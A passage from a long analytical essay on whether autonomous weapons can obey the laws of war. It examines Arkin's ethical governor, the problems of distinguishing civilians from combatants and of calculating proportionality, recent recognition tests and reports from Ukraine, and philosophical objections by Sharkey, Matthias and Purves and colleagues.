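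Sharkey writes that robots lack adequate senses for telling civilians from combatants. Cameras, lasers and heat sensors may reveal that something is human, but not much else, and British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by putting up their hoods. Robots also lack a usable definition of a civilian. A programmer has to spell out every step of a procedure, but the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as a person who is not a combatant. Finally, robots lack what Sharkey calls battlefield awareness, the everyday reasoning by which a soldier works out what people are doing and why. He suspects that no computer will ever match people at this, though he admits he could be surprised.

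Sharkey applies the objection to Arkin's governor, which he calls a "back-end system" because it depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody has yet built. By itself, it could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Arkin would probably agree, since he states this assumption openly, but they differ over whether anyone should plan weapons around it.

Three kinds of people show why appearance is not enough.

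**People who surrender.** A soldier who raises both hands probably wants to give up, but he might be signalling to a comrade. A man who puts down his rifle may be surrendering, or he may need both hands to drag a friend into cover. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty seconds to comply*, argues that robots will struggle here because it is hard to build an accurate model of the world from sensor data and because the signals people use to surrender depend on context. Better cameras would improve the model but would help much less with interpreting the context.

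The weapon must recognise when a fighter is wounded. An unconscious man and a sniper may both lie still in the grass with a rifle beside them, and both appear warm on a thermal camera. A soldier might remember that the unconscious man fell when the shooting started. Software would need to track him from before he fell and interpret the fall correctly.

**Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting** lose their protection only while they are doing so. A farmer who is burying a bomb in a road is a lawful target. The next day, the same farmer may be protected while he mends a drain on the same road in the same clothes. If the software classified him permanently, it would be wrong on one of those days.

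Even an accurate label such as "soldier" is therefore not enough for the governor, because it doesn't show whether the law permits an attack on that person now. Engineers could add classes such as "surrendering" or "wounded", but they would have to collect examples of each, as well as examples of people who only seem to be surrendering.

Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, thinks the objection rests on a fundamental mistake and concludes that modern autonomous weapons, despite real limitations, are a further step towards less brutal warfare. The objection is weak when commanders send a weapon only to places where there is nothing but military equipment. The weapon then has little to distinguish, and it would comply with the law mainly because people had chosen the right place for it. The published version of Sparrow's *Twenty Seconds to Comply* gives submarine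 warfare and attacks on air defences as possible examples.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to follow the same line. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the states that negotiate on autonomous weapons in Geneva, proposes to ban weapons whose target profile represents a person and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A tank remains a military object, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only schoolchildren by noon. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. This seems the right conclusion to draw from Sharkey's argument, which is much stronger against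 weapons that target people than against weapons that target radars. The argument still has some force for radars, since Sharkey notes that the Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

### Arkin's reply

Arkin expects sensors to improve. His design also connects the governor to the Global Information Grid, the American military's network for sharing intelligence, so that information from beyond the robot's own sensors can raise or lower the certainty about a target.

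Such a report may improve the odds more than a new camera would. Suppose an informer in the invented town leads the robot to a compound where half the people are combatants. With the original error rates, 95% of the people the software identified as combatants there would be combatants, compared with 28% in the streets. The software is unchanged, so the improvement comes from the informer and the analyst who believed him. If they were wrong and only a family lived there, everyone the software identified as a combatant would be a civilian.

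Networks also tend to fail where armies most want autonomous weapons. A Euromaidan Press summary of a *Forbes* report on Ukraine says that jamming reportedly brings down at least half of small drones piloted by video link before they reach a target. Ukrainian forces add AI to such drones so they can continue without the link. A weapon that has lost contact with its pilot has probably lost contact with the intelligence network too.

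Arkin's better argument is about self-preservation. Because a robot is expendable, a commander can give it a very high threshold and accept that it will sometimes let the enemy shoot first. That could produce something like the last row of the table, and it needs no breakthrough in perception as long as the software separates the groups well enough. But the armed force must be willing to tolerate the missed combatants. If those 8 men went on to ambush a convoy, the commander would face considerable pressure to lower τ before the next mission.

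### What recent tests and combat reports show

Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested freely available detection software on military footage that nobody could have used to train it. They work for European research institutes and arms manufacturers, which have no obvious reason to make the technology look bad. Their 3,316 frames show people and vehicles filmed from drones at a military site in France and from the ground near a Norwegian test facility. Snow, rain and trees hide some of them. The software had to find only "persons" and "vehicles", so it did not have to tell a tank from a family car.

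The models were scored by average precision, which rewards software for finding objects, avoiding false alarms and drawing an accurate box around each object. Without further training, every model scored at least 58% on people who filled a large part of the picture. No model reached 10% on small objects seen from the air, meaning those that covered less than about 32 by 32 pixels.

These scores make the software look somewhat worse than it is. It lost points when the box it drew around a tank left out the barrel, and it had not been trained on military pictures. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial, so an army's own system should do better. But if a whole person covers so few pixels, a raised hand covers hardly any, and training can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

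Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, did train their software on military pictures. They used 1,700 drone images and altered them to simulate thermal cameras, night vision and light fog. Depending on the version, 62% to 75% of the software's detections were correct, and it found 56% to 67% of the objects present. It did worst in the simulated fog. Its seven classes include "soldier" but not "civilian", so the test didn't measure how often it would mistake a civilian for a soldier, which is the error rate that matters in the example of the town.

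A good recogniser must also detect when it can't tell what an image shows. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) reports a test of five openly available models that answered questions about images of battlefield first aid. The model that recognised treatments best got 85% right, but it declined to answer in only 26% of the cases where it should have. Another recognised 74% and correctly declined 93% of the time. The test didn't include identifying wounded enemies. Still, an army that chose its software by recognition scores alone would have picked the model least suited to a governor, which relies on the recogniser to flag uncertainty.

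Newer models can explain their classifications in words, but this may not answer Spiegel's worry, because a wrong classification can come with a reason that sounds as sensible as the reason for a correct one. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a simulation in which three small commercial models had to decide whether approaching drones were civilian or hostile. Shown the same white quadcopter, Claude Haiku 4.5 called it a harmless civilian drone because of its camera housing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it hostile because of its propeller guards. All three models confused the categories at least once, though larger models may well do better.

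The war in Ukraine provides combat experience, though little of it bears on distinction. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reports that drones that once recognised targets at 300 metres now do so at about one kilometre on average in combat and at up to two in ideal conditions. The Decoder's summary of the same research, *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, adds that the software can identify infantry as well as tanks, artillery and other vehicles. Sharkey's remark that sensors reveal little more than the presence of a human is therefore out of date, but his remarks about context still hold, because recognising infantry at a kilometre doesn't reveal whether they are surrendering.

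Failures occur even with large, obvious targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Developers of Ukrainian AI drones claim that 80% hit their targets, but a front-line commander quoted by Euromaidan Press reported mixed results. A hit rate measures only whether drones strike what they aim at, so it would count a drone that aimed at an ambulance and hit it as a success.

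DevDroid makes machine guns that detect and track people automatically. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, the company's head says that the guns have no automatic firing option because of concerns over friendly fire. The company could enable one but wants more experience first. Soldiers on its own side wear known uniforms and want the gun to recognise them. If the engineers do not yet trust the software to recognise these soldiers, they have little reason to trust it to identify strangers.

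An attack without such caution may already have happened. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi said that a unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar had tested ten fully autonomous drones about two years earlier. The drones flew a few kilometres to the front, then switched to a "Terminator mode" to search for and attack targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, as Tyson (2026) reports in *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* adds that the drones sent back no video. Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, and the unit concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyi did not supervise the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats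 the story as unconfirmed.

If the account is true, people made the legal judgement when they chose the area, assuming that anyone in it was an enemy who was still fighting. They may have had good reason to think there were no civilians at that part of the front, but they could not know in advance whether a soldier there would be wounded or trying to surrender. Without a recording, nobody can find out whether this was true of any of the men killed.

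### Minimally-just AI: recognising only what the weapon must spare

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the Australian researchers Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz (2018) propose software that has to recognise much less than Arkin's governor. They call the governor an attempt at "maximally-just" AI because it has to reason about everything that the law and the rules of engagement permit. Their "minimally-just" version, MinAI, recognises only what the weapon must not attack: protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places, signs of surrender and people who are hors de combat. Humans choose the target, and the weapon breaks off the attack if it unexpectedly detects any of these there. A missile heading for a Red Cross building would abort when its seeker detected the emblem on the roof.

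The task is easier because a red cross on a white background is meant to be recognised from a distance and looks much the same everywhere. The errors also do less damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people order 1,000 strikes and that 10 of them would hit a marked hospital or aid station by mistake. MinAI recognises 8 of the 10 emblems and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other 990 strikes. Eight protected sites survive. Two are hit, as they would have been without the software, and about 20 lawful strikes fail. Soldiers may die because those strikes failed, but the software has not caused an attack on any civilian, whereas in the town every false identification exposed a civilian to attack.

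MinAI achieves this safety by leaving people most of the task of distinguishing civilians from combatants. The 49 misidentified civilians in the town would not have been wearing red crosses, and nearly all civilians in any war carry no emblem. The software would improve a guided missile whose target an officer has chosen. In a weapon that chooses its own targets, it would protect a marked ambulance but not a farmer. Its list also includes surrender and wounds, which are as hard for MinAI to recognise as for Arkin's governor. Galliott and Scholz acknowledge that some items are harder to recognise than others and mention surrender beacons, which would help only soldiers who had one.

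Smoke, damage or a bad angle can hide an emblem, and an enemy can tamper with one. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers added marks that looked like ordinary wear to stop signs, and an image classifier then classified every one as a speed-limit sign. Another team found that software which first locates a sign in the whole scene still recognised the altered signs every time. According to that team, the first experiment worked only because its pictures were already perfectly cropped. The second result is reassuring about this one kind of tampering, but Galliott and Scholz call for more research and want states to share pictures and code so that others can look for weaknesses.

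Deliberate misuse is harder to handle. If a painted red cross stops missiles, somebody will paint one on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this would be a war crime, that the Red Cross could help to expose false emblems, and that MinAI reacts only to *unexpected* emblems. Once planners know about the cross and have decided that it is false, they can order the attack and the weapon will carry it out.

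That closes the loophole but also narrows the protection. If planners wrongly believe that a real hospital is an enemy headquarters, they will expect its emblem too, and the missile will not turn away. MinAI can catch an oversight or a late change, such as an aid station that moved in overnight, but not a bad decision by the people who chose the target.

The solution also doesn't work for surrender, because planners can't list in advance who will surrender. Soldiers who learned that raised hands stop a drone might raise them whenever one appeared and pick up their rifles once it had gone. The designers could let the weapon keep sparing them, but an army would not tolerate that for long. Or they could program it to distinguish sincere surrenders from false ones, but that would require the understanding of context that Sharkey says machines lack.

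## Weighing civilian harm by calculation

Even if a weapon's software recognised every person and building correctly, an attack on a lawful target could kill too many civilians. Arkin's governor checks for this by calculation, after testing the prohibitions and obligations. His group demonstrated the method with a convoy near a hospital and published enough figures for a reader to follow most of the reasoning by hand.

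### A convoy, a hospital and a taxi

The simulated aircraft finds an enemy convoy in the second kill zone. A hospital stands close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and an occupied taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the convoy as a target, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is active. The governor must now select a weapon and a release position.

For each weapon, the researchers invented a chance of destroying a convoy of two to four vehicles and three distances within which the weapon does harm:

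| Weapon | Chance of destroying the convoy | Harms combatants within | Harms noncombatants within | Damages buildings within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

In this scenario, the aircraft carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The radius within which the software counts noncombatants as casualties is twice the radius for combatants, which builds in some caution. For example, it counts a civilian 1,500 ft from the bomb as a casualty, but not a soldier at the same distance.

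The governor also needs a limit on harm. Planners rate the "military necessity" of destroying the target from 1 to 5, and a second table, also hypothetical, gives the harm that each rating permits:

| Military necessity | No civilian harm | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
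| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The search then runs as follows:

1. The governor takes the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. It goes through the release positions from which that weapon would destroy the target and discards any that would break a prohibition.
3. For each remaining position it estimates the "carnage", which covers damage to buildings and casualties among noncombatants, combatants and friendly troops. It keeps the position with the lowest figure.
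4. If the table permits that much harm, the search ends and the aircraft attacks. If not, the governor tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

For the convoy, the governor first considers using the bomb. It discards release positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy isn't important enough to justify that. It then finds a position that leaves both buildings standing and permits the attack. The taxi is still within reach of the blast. The researchers acknowledge that its occupants may die, but they count this as low harm and call the release position ethical.

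### Choices hidden in the search

The search compares release positions for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon that passes. Because the GBU-12 bomb passes, the governor finds the least harmful way to drop it and never considers the aircraft's four Hellfire missiles, which might do far less harm. By the researchers' figures, a Hellfire endangers noncombatants only within 20 ft, so the people in the taxi would be safe unless it was almost touching the trucks. One missile has only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, but if the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would give about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 90% for one bomb. An officer who knew that the target was of low importance might well accept the worse odds to spare the taxi.

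Programming the governor to minimise harm across all weapons would not solve this, because it would then select the chain gun, which harms nobody more than a foot away but has a 2% chance of destroying the convoy. Somebody has to decide how much effectiveness to give up for each civilian spared. Arkin's group made that decision when it put the most effective weapon first, but a commander who looked only at the two tables would not know the decision had been made.

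The researchers say that the search follows philosopher Michael Walzer's "principle of double intention." Under this principle, soldiers must not aim at civilians, and they must also try to reduce the harm to them and accept some disadvantage to themselves in doing so. The search does reduce the harm, but it accepts a less effective weapon only when the table rules out the more effective ones.

The published search also varies only the weapon and the release position, and has no step for waiting. The taxi might drive off in two minutes, or the convoy might move on to an empty stretch of road. A careful pilot would consider waiting, since the duty to take precautions applies to the timing of an attack as well as the choice of weapon.

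A less visible problem is that the governor tests buildings against the bomb's 500 ft radius but calculates expected noncombatant casualties out to 2,000 ft, over an area 16 times as large. If the apartment building stood 800 ft from the impact, it would count as undamaged, although anyone at its front door would be well within the casualty radius. The researchers mention only the taxi's occupants as possible dead. Perhaps the building was more than 2,000 ft from the impact, which would put it at least 1,000 ft from the convoy. Otherwise, the program must treat an undamaged building as protecting everybody in and around it. The safety of the hospital's patients depends on the same assumption. Because the two buildings lie to the west and north, protecting them moves the impact south or east, possibly towards the taxi.

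The group's two scenarios also protect places in different ways. At the cemetery, the soldiers are safe because they are near a protected site. Being near a hospital does not protect the convoy, because the hospital rule depends only on whether the bomb would damage the building. Either rule is defensible, but under the cemetery rule an enemy could shelter every convoy beside a hospital, and under the hospital rule the aircraft might attack the mourners if it had a small enough weapon. A programmer's wording of the condition determines which rule the aircraft follows.

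Even the convoy's importance is uncertain. The researchers' description of the mission rates such targets as relatively low, at 2 out of 5, but their description of the attack calls the necessity moderate. The table permits only low harm at level 2 and up to medium harm at level 3. The discrepancy doesn't affect the taxi, because hitting it counts as low harm, which both levels permit. If a bus were in the same spot, the discrepancy could determine whether its passengers lived. The governor would not detect such an error on a real mission, because it uses the rating without checking it.

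### What a reasonable commander would judge excessive

The law of war contains no table for calculating whether the civilian harm expected from an attack was excessive. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

The military advantage has to be concrete and direct, and come from the particular attack. Three trucks carrying ammunition to a unit about to storm a town matter more than the same trucks driving home empty. In the scenario, one rating covers all the targets in the area, so both convoys would get the same rating. The columns for harm are just as coarse and don't give the number of deaths, so somebody still has to decide whether "low" covers a taxi driver alone or a family of five.

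At level 5, the table departs from the law, under which an attack on even the most valuable target can be excessive. The table permits high harm with no upper limit, so once planners have given a target the top rating, no number of civilian deaths can stop the attack at this step. The prohibitions would still protect the hospital, but the bomb could bring down the apartment building. A real armed force could add a ceiling, but it would have to choose the number itself because the law does not supply one.

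Level 1 is more promising. It forbids any attack that the software expects to harm civilians, so nobody has to weigh civilian lives against the value of a target. If planners had rated the convoy at 1, the governor would have rejected the bomb because of the taxi and gone on to consider the Hellfire. If the obligation to attack convoys still applied at that level, the aircraft would have attacked without endangering the taxi. An armed force could build a weapon with only this row of the table and refer every other case to a person. It would lose some targets, and civilians' safety would still depend on the accuracy of the software's estimate, but the software would no longer have to judge how much harm is excessive.

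### Human Rights Watch and the estimates that armies already use

The best-known case for a ban is *Losing Humanity* (2012), by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch. According to Stop Killer Robots' summary, *Losing Humanity report*, Human Rights Watch warned that fully autonomous weapons would inherently lack human qualities that act as legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter. In the convoy attack, a legal check would be an officer's judgement that the deaths in the taxi were excessive. A non-legal check might be a pilot's reluctance to kill a driver he can see.

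The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, applied the criticism to proportionality. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, quotes the campaign's view that robots would lack the judgement and grasp of context needed to evaluate whether an attack is proportionate.

Defenders of such software can reply that armies already calculate civilian harm. Before a planned air strike, American staff officers map the surrounding buildings, look up the weapon's effects and estimate how many civilians are likely to be nearby at that hour. If the estimate is too high, they try another bomb, fuse or angle of attack. Arkin's search resembles this procedure, and few people think the procedure itself is wrong.

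But an estimate is only a forecast. A computer may well predict blast better than a tired officer can, and Human Rights Watch's criticism doesn't rule that out. In the existing procedure, a commander then weighs the forecast against the military advantage and may refuse to attack. American forces use their categories of harm to determine who must decide, and a high estimate sends the decision to a more senior commander. Arkin's group instead uses its table to determine whether the aircraft fires. The reply therefore supports step 3 of the search, which calculates carnage, but not step 4.

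A post on the national security site Lawfare reversed Human Rights Watch's argument, warning that a ban could itself erode distinction and proportionality. The harm would be serious if machines came to spare more civilians than soldiers do and the law kept armies from using them. The legal scholars Anderson and Waxman prefer to let codes of conduct develop gradually from existing legal and ethical principles. Such a code might require a ceiling at level 5 or forbid a weapon to go beyond level 1, though an armed force could set both rules itself.

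Supporters have a better case when no weighing is needed. Dakota Digital Academy's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* gives the example of the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which an American aircraft attacked in October 2015. On Arkin's model, planners would load the coordinates of hospitals, schools and other protected places, and a drone could not fire at them. This restriction would apply regardless of the target's rating, as it does for the hospital near the convoy. It would not help the people in the taxi, because no list of protected places includes a taxi.

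### Matthias on the steam engine and the robot

Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who worked as a software developer for more than a decade, thinks the word "governor" is misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants Watt's governor to work, because an engine that races out of control is no use to him. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) argues that the designers and operators of a war robot have a conflict of interest that the engine's owner does not, and that this makes effective control by Arkin's governor impossible. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, he said that morality has to be impartial and so will sometimes favour the enemy, and that a military programming its own robots will therefore choose a version of morality that favours its own side.

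The convoy scenario gives Matthias some support. The armed force that wants the trucks destroyed would also rate their importance and fill in the table that limits the harm. It would have a motive to write 3 instead of 2, and the people in the taxi would have nobody to object on their behalf. But "impossible" is too strong, because armies do keep rules that make them give up targets, partly to protect their reputation and partly because they want the enemy to keep the same rules. The force's conflict of interest is a good reason to let outsiders check the values. Matthias wants public code, democratic approval and modules built by independent third parties, but he expects none of this in practice because the military pays the programmers and keeps their work secret.

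Matthias also criticizes the metaphor because a steam governor corrects deviations from a set speed, whereas morality doesn't consist of correcting deviations from a reference action. An engineer can read the speed off a dial, but no instrument shows how many deaths in a taxi would be justified by destroying a convoy. The ethical governor can only compare its estimate with the table, so if the table is wrong, the aircraft may carry out an unlawful attack even if every part of the software works as designed.

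Matthias thinks this model of control leaves out conscience and dissent. He reminded Reisener and Lehr of Germans who refused orders under the Nazis and of people in the Arab Spring who would not shoot their fellow citizens. Arkin's governor can also refuse an attack, but only on grounds that the armed forces have programmed. An essay from the University of Southern Denmark suggests that a machine's refusal could have the same consequences as a person's decision to obey the law, yet be "some third thing" rather than compliance or non-compliance. Nobody on the convoy mission can refuse in the way Matthias has in mind, because the person who wrote the obligation to attack convoys has never seen the taxi.

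Soldiers also disobey in less admirable ways, as the survey of American troops in Iraq suggests. When the interviewers raised this, Matthias answered that every shop has some shoplifters and nobody proposes to let only machines do the shopping. The comparison weakens his case, because shops do use cameras and alarms to stop thieves, and an ethics module that blocked unlawful attacks by soldiers would serve a similar purpose. His answer is a better argument against armies that want to replace soldiers with machines.

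Matthias also complains that rules of engagement contradict one another. Arkin's book quotes rules from the Kosovo conflict that protect civilian objects but make enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets, which Matthias takes to include airliners. The example is weaker than he supposes, because in Arkin's governor a prohibition always overrides an order to attack, so the airliner would be safe if the software recognised it. His more general charge is that Arkin confuses laws, the principles of just war, rules of engagement and morality, and the convoy example supports this. The protection of the hospital is law, "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is an order, and the harm table is the researchers' own invention. Yet the aircraft may fire only if all three are satisfied, as if they had the same standing.

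### Whether moral judgement can become code

Matthias's worry about secret, self-serving programmers would shrink if honest outsiders wrote the software. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, look for objections that no improvement in software or institutions could remove. Their argument about codifiability, as Philosophical Disquisitions sets it out, has two premises:

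1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that people can reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise, Purves and colleagues draw on John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement rests on general principles at all, since people judge each case by its particulars. Purves and colleagues add that many philosophers who believe in principles, including John Stuart Mill, still think applying them takes judgement. More rules would not remove that need, because applying them would take judgement too.

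If the trucks have stopped near the hospital to unload wounded soldiers, the governor still gives the same answer, because the convoy, the bomb and the distances are the same. A programmer could add a rule about convoys that carry the wounded, and then one about drivers who have run out of fuel and are waiting to surrender. McDowell predicts that such a list will never be finished.

Codifiability is a much stronger objection to software that permits attacks than to software that only vetoes them. If the module could only block attacks that a person had already approved, then wherever its rules had a gap, the decision would still rest on that person's judgement. On the convoy mission no person reviews the particular attack, so wherever the rules have a gap, the aircraft may kill people whom an officer would have spared.

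The first premise is weaker than the second. It fits Arkin's governor, which follows written rules, but *Philosophical Disquisitions* points out that machine learning lets a program infer principles from sample cases. A model trained on thousands of officers' verdicts would need no written definition of "excessive". It might judge poorly, as Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's small model did on everyday examples, and verdicts on air strikes would be harder to collect and more disputed. But these difficulties are practical, and Purves and colleagues claim that their conclusion holds for all future machines. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, also argues that coding restrictions keep autonomous weapons from being full ethical agents. Written instructions become a weaker basis for a permanent limit as software relies less on them.

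### Right reasons and dead passengers

Purves and colleagues also argue that whoever kills in war must do so for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all. This objection would apply even if a machine's decisions were always as good as a person's. In support, they describe a soldier who fights out of racial hatred but stays within the rules, and a sociopath who is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would be uneasy about sending either to war. A few sociopaths will always get into an army, but Purves and colleagues see an important difference between tolerating this and deploying large numbers of them as a policy.

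Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. On the convoy mission, an empirical mistake would be mistaking the taxi for an enemy vehicle, and a practical mistake would be releasing the bomb a second late. A moral mistake would be getting all the facts right but wrongly concluding that destroying the trucks is worth killing the people in the taxi. They accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers.

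*Philosophical Disquisitions* uses invented numbers to press that concession. In its example, a soldier with sound moral judgement is slow and misreads the battlefield, so he attacks the wrong target 20% of the time, while a machine with no grasp of moral reasons does so 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, choosing the soldier would mean attacking the wrong people 15 more times, and his good reasons would be little comfort to them.

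Several philosophers agree that conduct should decide the matter. MacIntosh (2021), in *Fire and Forget*, argues that anyone would choose a morally good robot that kills only those who deserve it over a bad human who kills others. He concludes that we need "meaningful moral control" rather than human control. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) goes further, claiming that states would be obliged to use autonomous weapons that followed the laws of war as well as crewed drones do on average, because fewer soldiers would suffer psychological harm and guilt. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies to Purves and colleagues that real soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but cannot be relied on to do so. He thinks a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to such soldiers,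 and that a concern for reasons would favour only ideal troops. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also calls Purves and colleagues' argument unsound.

Purves and colleagues already concede much to their critics. They don't want an absolute ban, and they accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh the lack of right reasons. They discuss a smart landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Because this mine would select whom to kill without moral reasons, their argument counts against it but not against an ordinary mine, which doesn't select its victims. They admit this, and also that the smart mine would be better at sparing civilians. They and their critics therefore disagree mainly about how many lives would have to be saved to outweigh the lack of right reasons.

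In a later paper, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins base the complaint on respect, arguing that a machine disrespects the person it kills because it cannot understand the value of a human life. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow also moves from what machines can do to the respect that attackers owe their targets. This argument fits the soldiers in the trucks, because the law allows the aircraft to kill them and they can object only to how it does so. The people in the taxi can make the simpler complaint that a missile would probably not have killed them.

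Judging Arkin's governor by its conduct alone therefore doesn't vindicate it. The hospital is still standing, but the taxi was hit even though the aircraft had a safer weapon on board. MacIntosh's comparison also assumes a robot that is already morally good and a commander with good aims, and Matthias would deny that armies can be trusted to supply either. MacIntosh does allow for mistakes, since people can learn from an attack by surveying the scene and talking to witnesses and relatives. Planners might then change the table or the order of the search, but only after the first taxi had been hit.

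Another difficulty in judging proportionality by conduct is that the right answer can be disputed. Investigators can often find out afterwards whether a dead man was a combatant, so an error rate such as 5% or 20% makes sense for mistakes about who someone was. Whether the deaths in the taxi were excessive is a matter of judgement, and no later discovery about the passengers would settle it. Researchers could ask a panel of experienced officers to judge a few hundred simulated attacks and compare the governor's decisions with theirs. In clear cases, such as a crowded apartment building destroyed to hit one truck, the panel would probably agree and the comparison would be fair. In close cases the officers would disagree, and the governor's score would depend on who sat on the panel. The objection about codifiability is therefore also a practical problem, because researchers can't count a machine's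 moral mistakes without a standard for the right answer.

One way to avoid the problem is to use the weapon only in places where close cases are unlikely. *A case for "killer robots"* reports an argument by Burri (2018) that such weapons don't need to be capable of sophisticated moral reasoning, as long as a conscientious commander uses them only where the weapons can identify conditions that are sufficient to make harm permissible. A convoy on an empty desert road might meet that standard. By the same standard, the worst decision in Arkin's scenario was to draw a kill zone around a hospital and an apartment building, which somebody did before take-off.

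## Rules written before the mission as a form of human control

The best case for ethics modules as a form of human control starts from the idea that if planners can make a mission's worst decision before take-off, they can make its good decisions then too. People choose which targets a weapon may attack, which places it must avoid, how certain an identification has to be and how much civilian harm is too much. The weapon later applies these choices without adding any of its own, perhaps far beyond radio range.

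Armies already control soldiers through rules written in advance. Officers and lawyers have weeks to argue about the rules of engagement that a private at a checkpoint may have three seconds to apply. A written rule also helps investigators find out who ordered what. When jamming cuts the link to a weapon, people can control it only through decisions they made beforehand.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who opposes autonomous weapons, gives some unintended support to the case for counting rules written before a mission as human control. In 2012 he demanded that the person who verifies the targets and starts an attack have time to deliberate, be well trained and informed, and answer for the result. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) opens with this passage. An operator with seconds to stop a fast weapon can't deliberate, but the officers who write its limits a month earlier can. However,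 those officers have no targets to verify yet, and Asaro wants the person who verifies the targets to do the deliberating. Several researchers have tried to solve this problem.

### Mission orders that software can check

Don Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university in California, write orders for unmanned vessels much as a captain gives orders to a crew. They set out the method in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (2018). They do not try to give the robot moral judgement. In their view it needs precise orders with limits, which naval officers already know how to write. The method works roughly as follows:

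1. The commander divides the mission into goals, such as reaching an area or tracking a ship. For each goal, the order states what the robot does next if it succeeds, if it fails, or if a constraint stops it.
2. The commander attaches the constraints, which may forbid the robot to leave an area or to use a weapon without a person's permission.
3. Staff write the order in a fixed vocabulary that both officers and software can read.
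4. A program checks that the order is complete and that its parts do not contradict each other.
5. Staff run the order in simulation, and the commander approves it.
6. The robot carries out the order, while separate software handles details such as steering.

An invented order for an unmanned boat that protects a merchant ship from pirates might look like this:

| Goal | Next step after success | Next step after failure or a constraint |
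|---|---|---|
| 1. Reach the merchant ship | Goal 2 | Goal 5 |
| 2. Identify the pirates' boat | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Get the commander's permission to fire | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
| 4. Disable the pirates' engine | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Return to base | End | End |

If failures and constraints are counted separately, the boat can reach goal 5 by nine routes. A commander can review all nine before signing. This is an advantage over Arkin's governor, whose rules are stored in separate records that nobody has to read as a single plan.

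But the nine routes describe only the order, not what is actually at sea. Goal 2 succeeds whenever the software reports that it has found the pirates, so the same route applies whether the software has found their boat or mistaken a fishing boat for it. The checking program can usefully prove that an order is consistent, but not that it is wise. If the commander deleted goal 3 and the constraint behind it, the robot boat would become an autonomous weapon, and the order would still pass the check.

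### Goal functions that price every outcome

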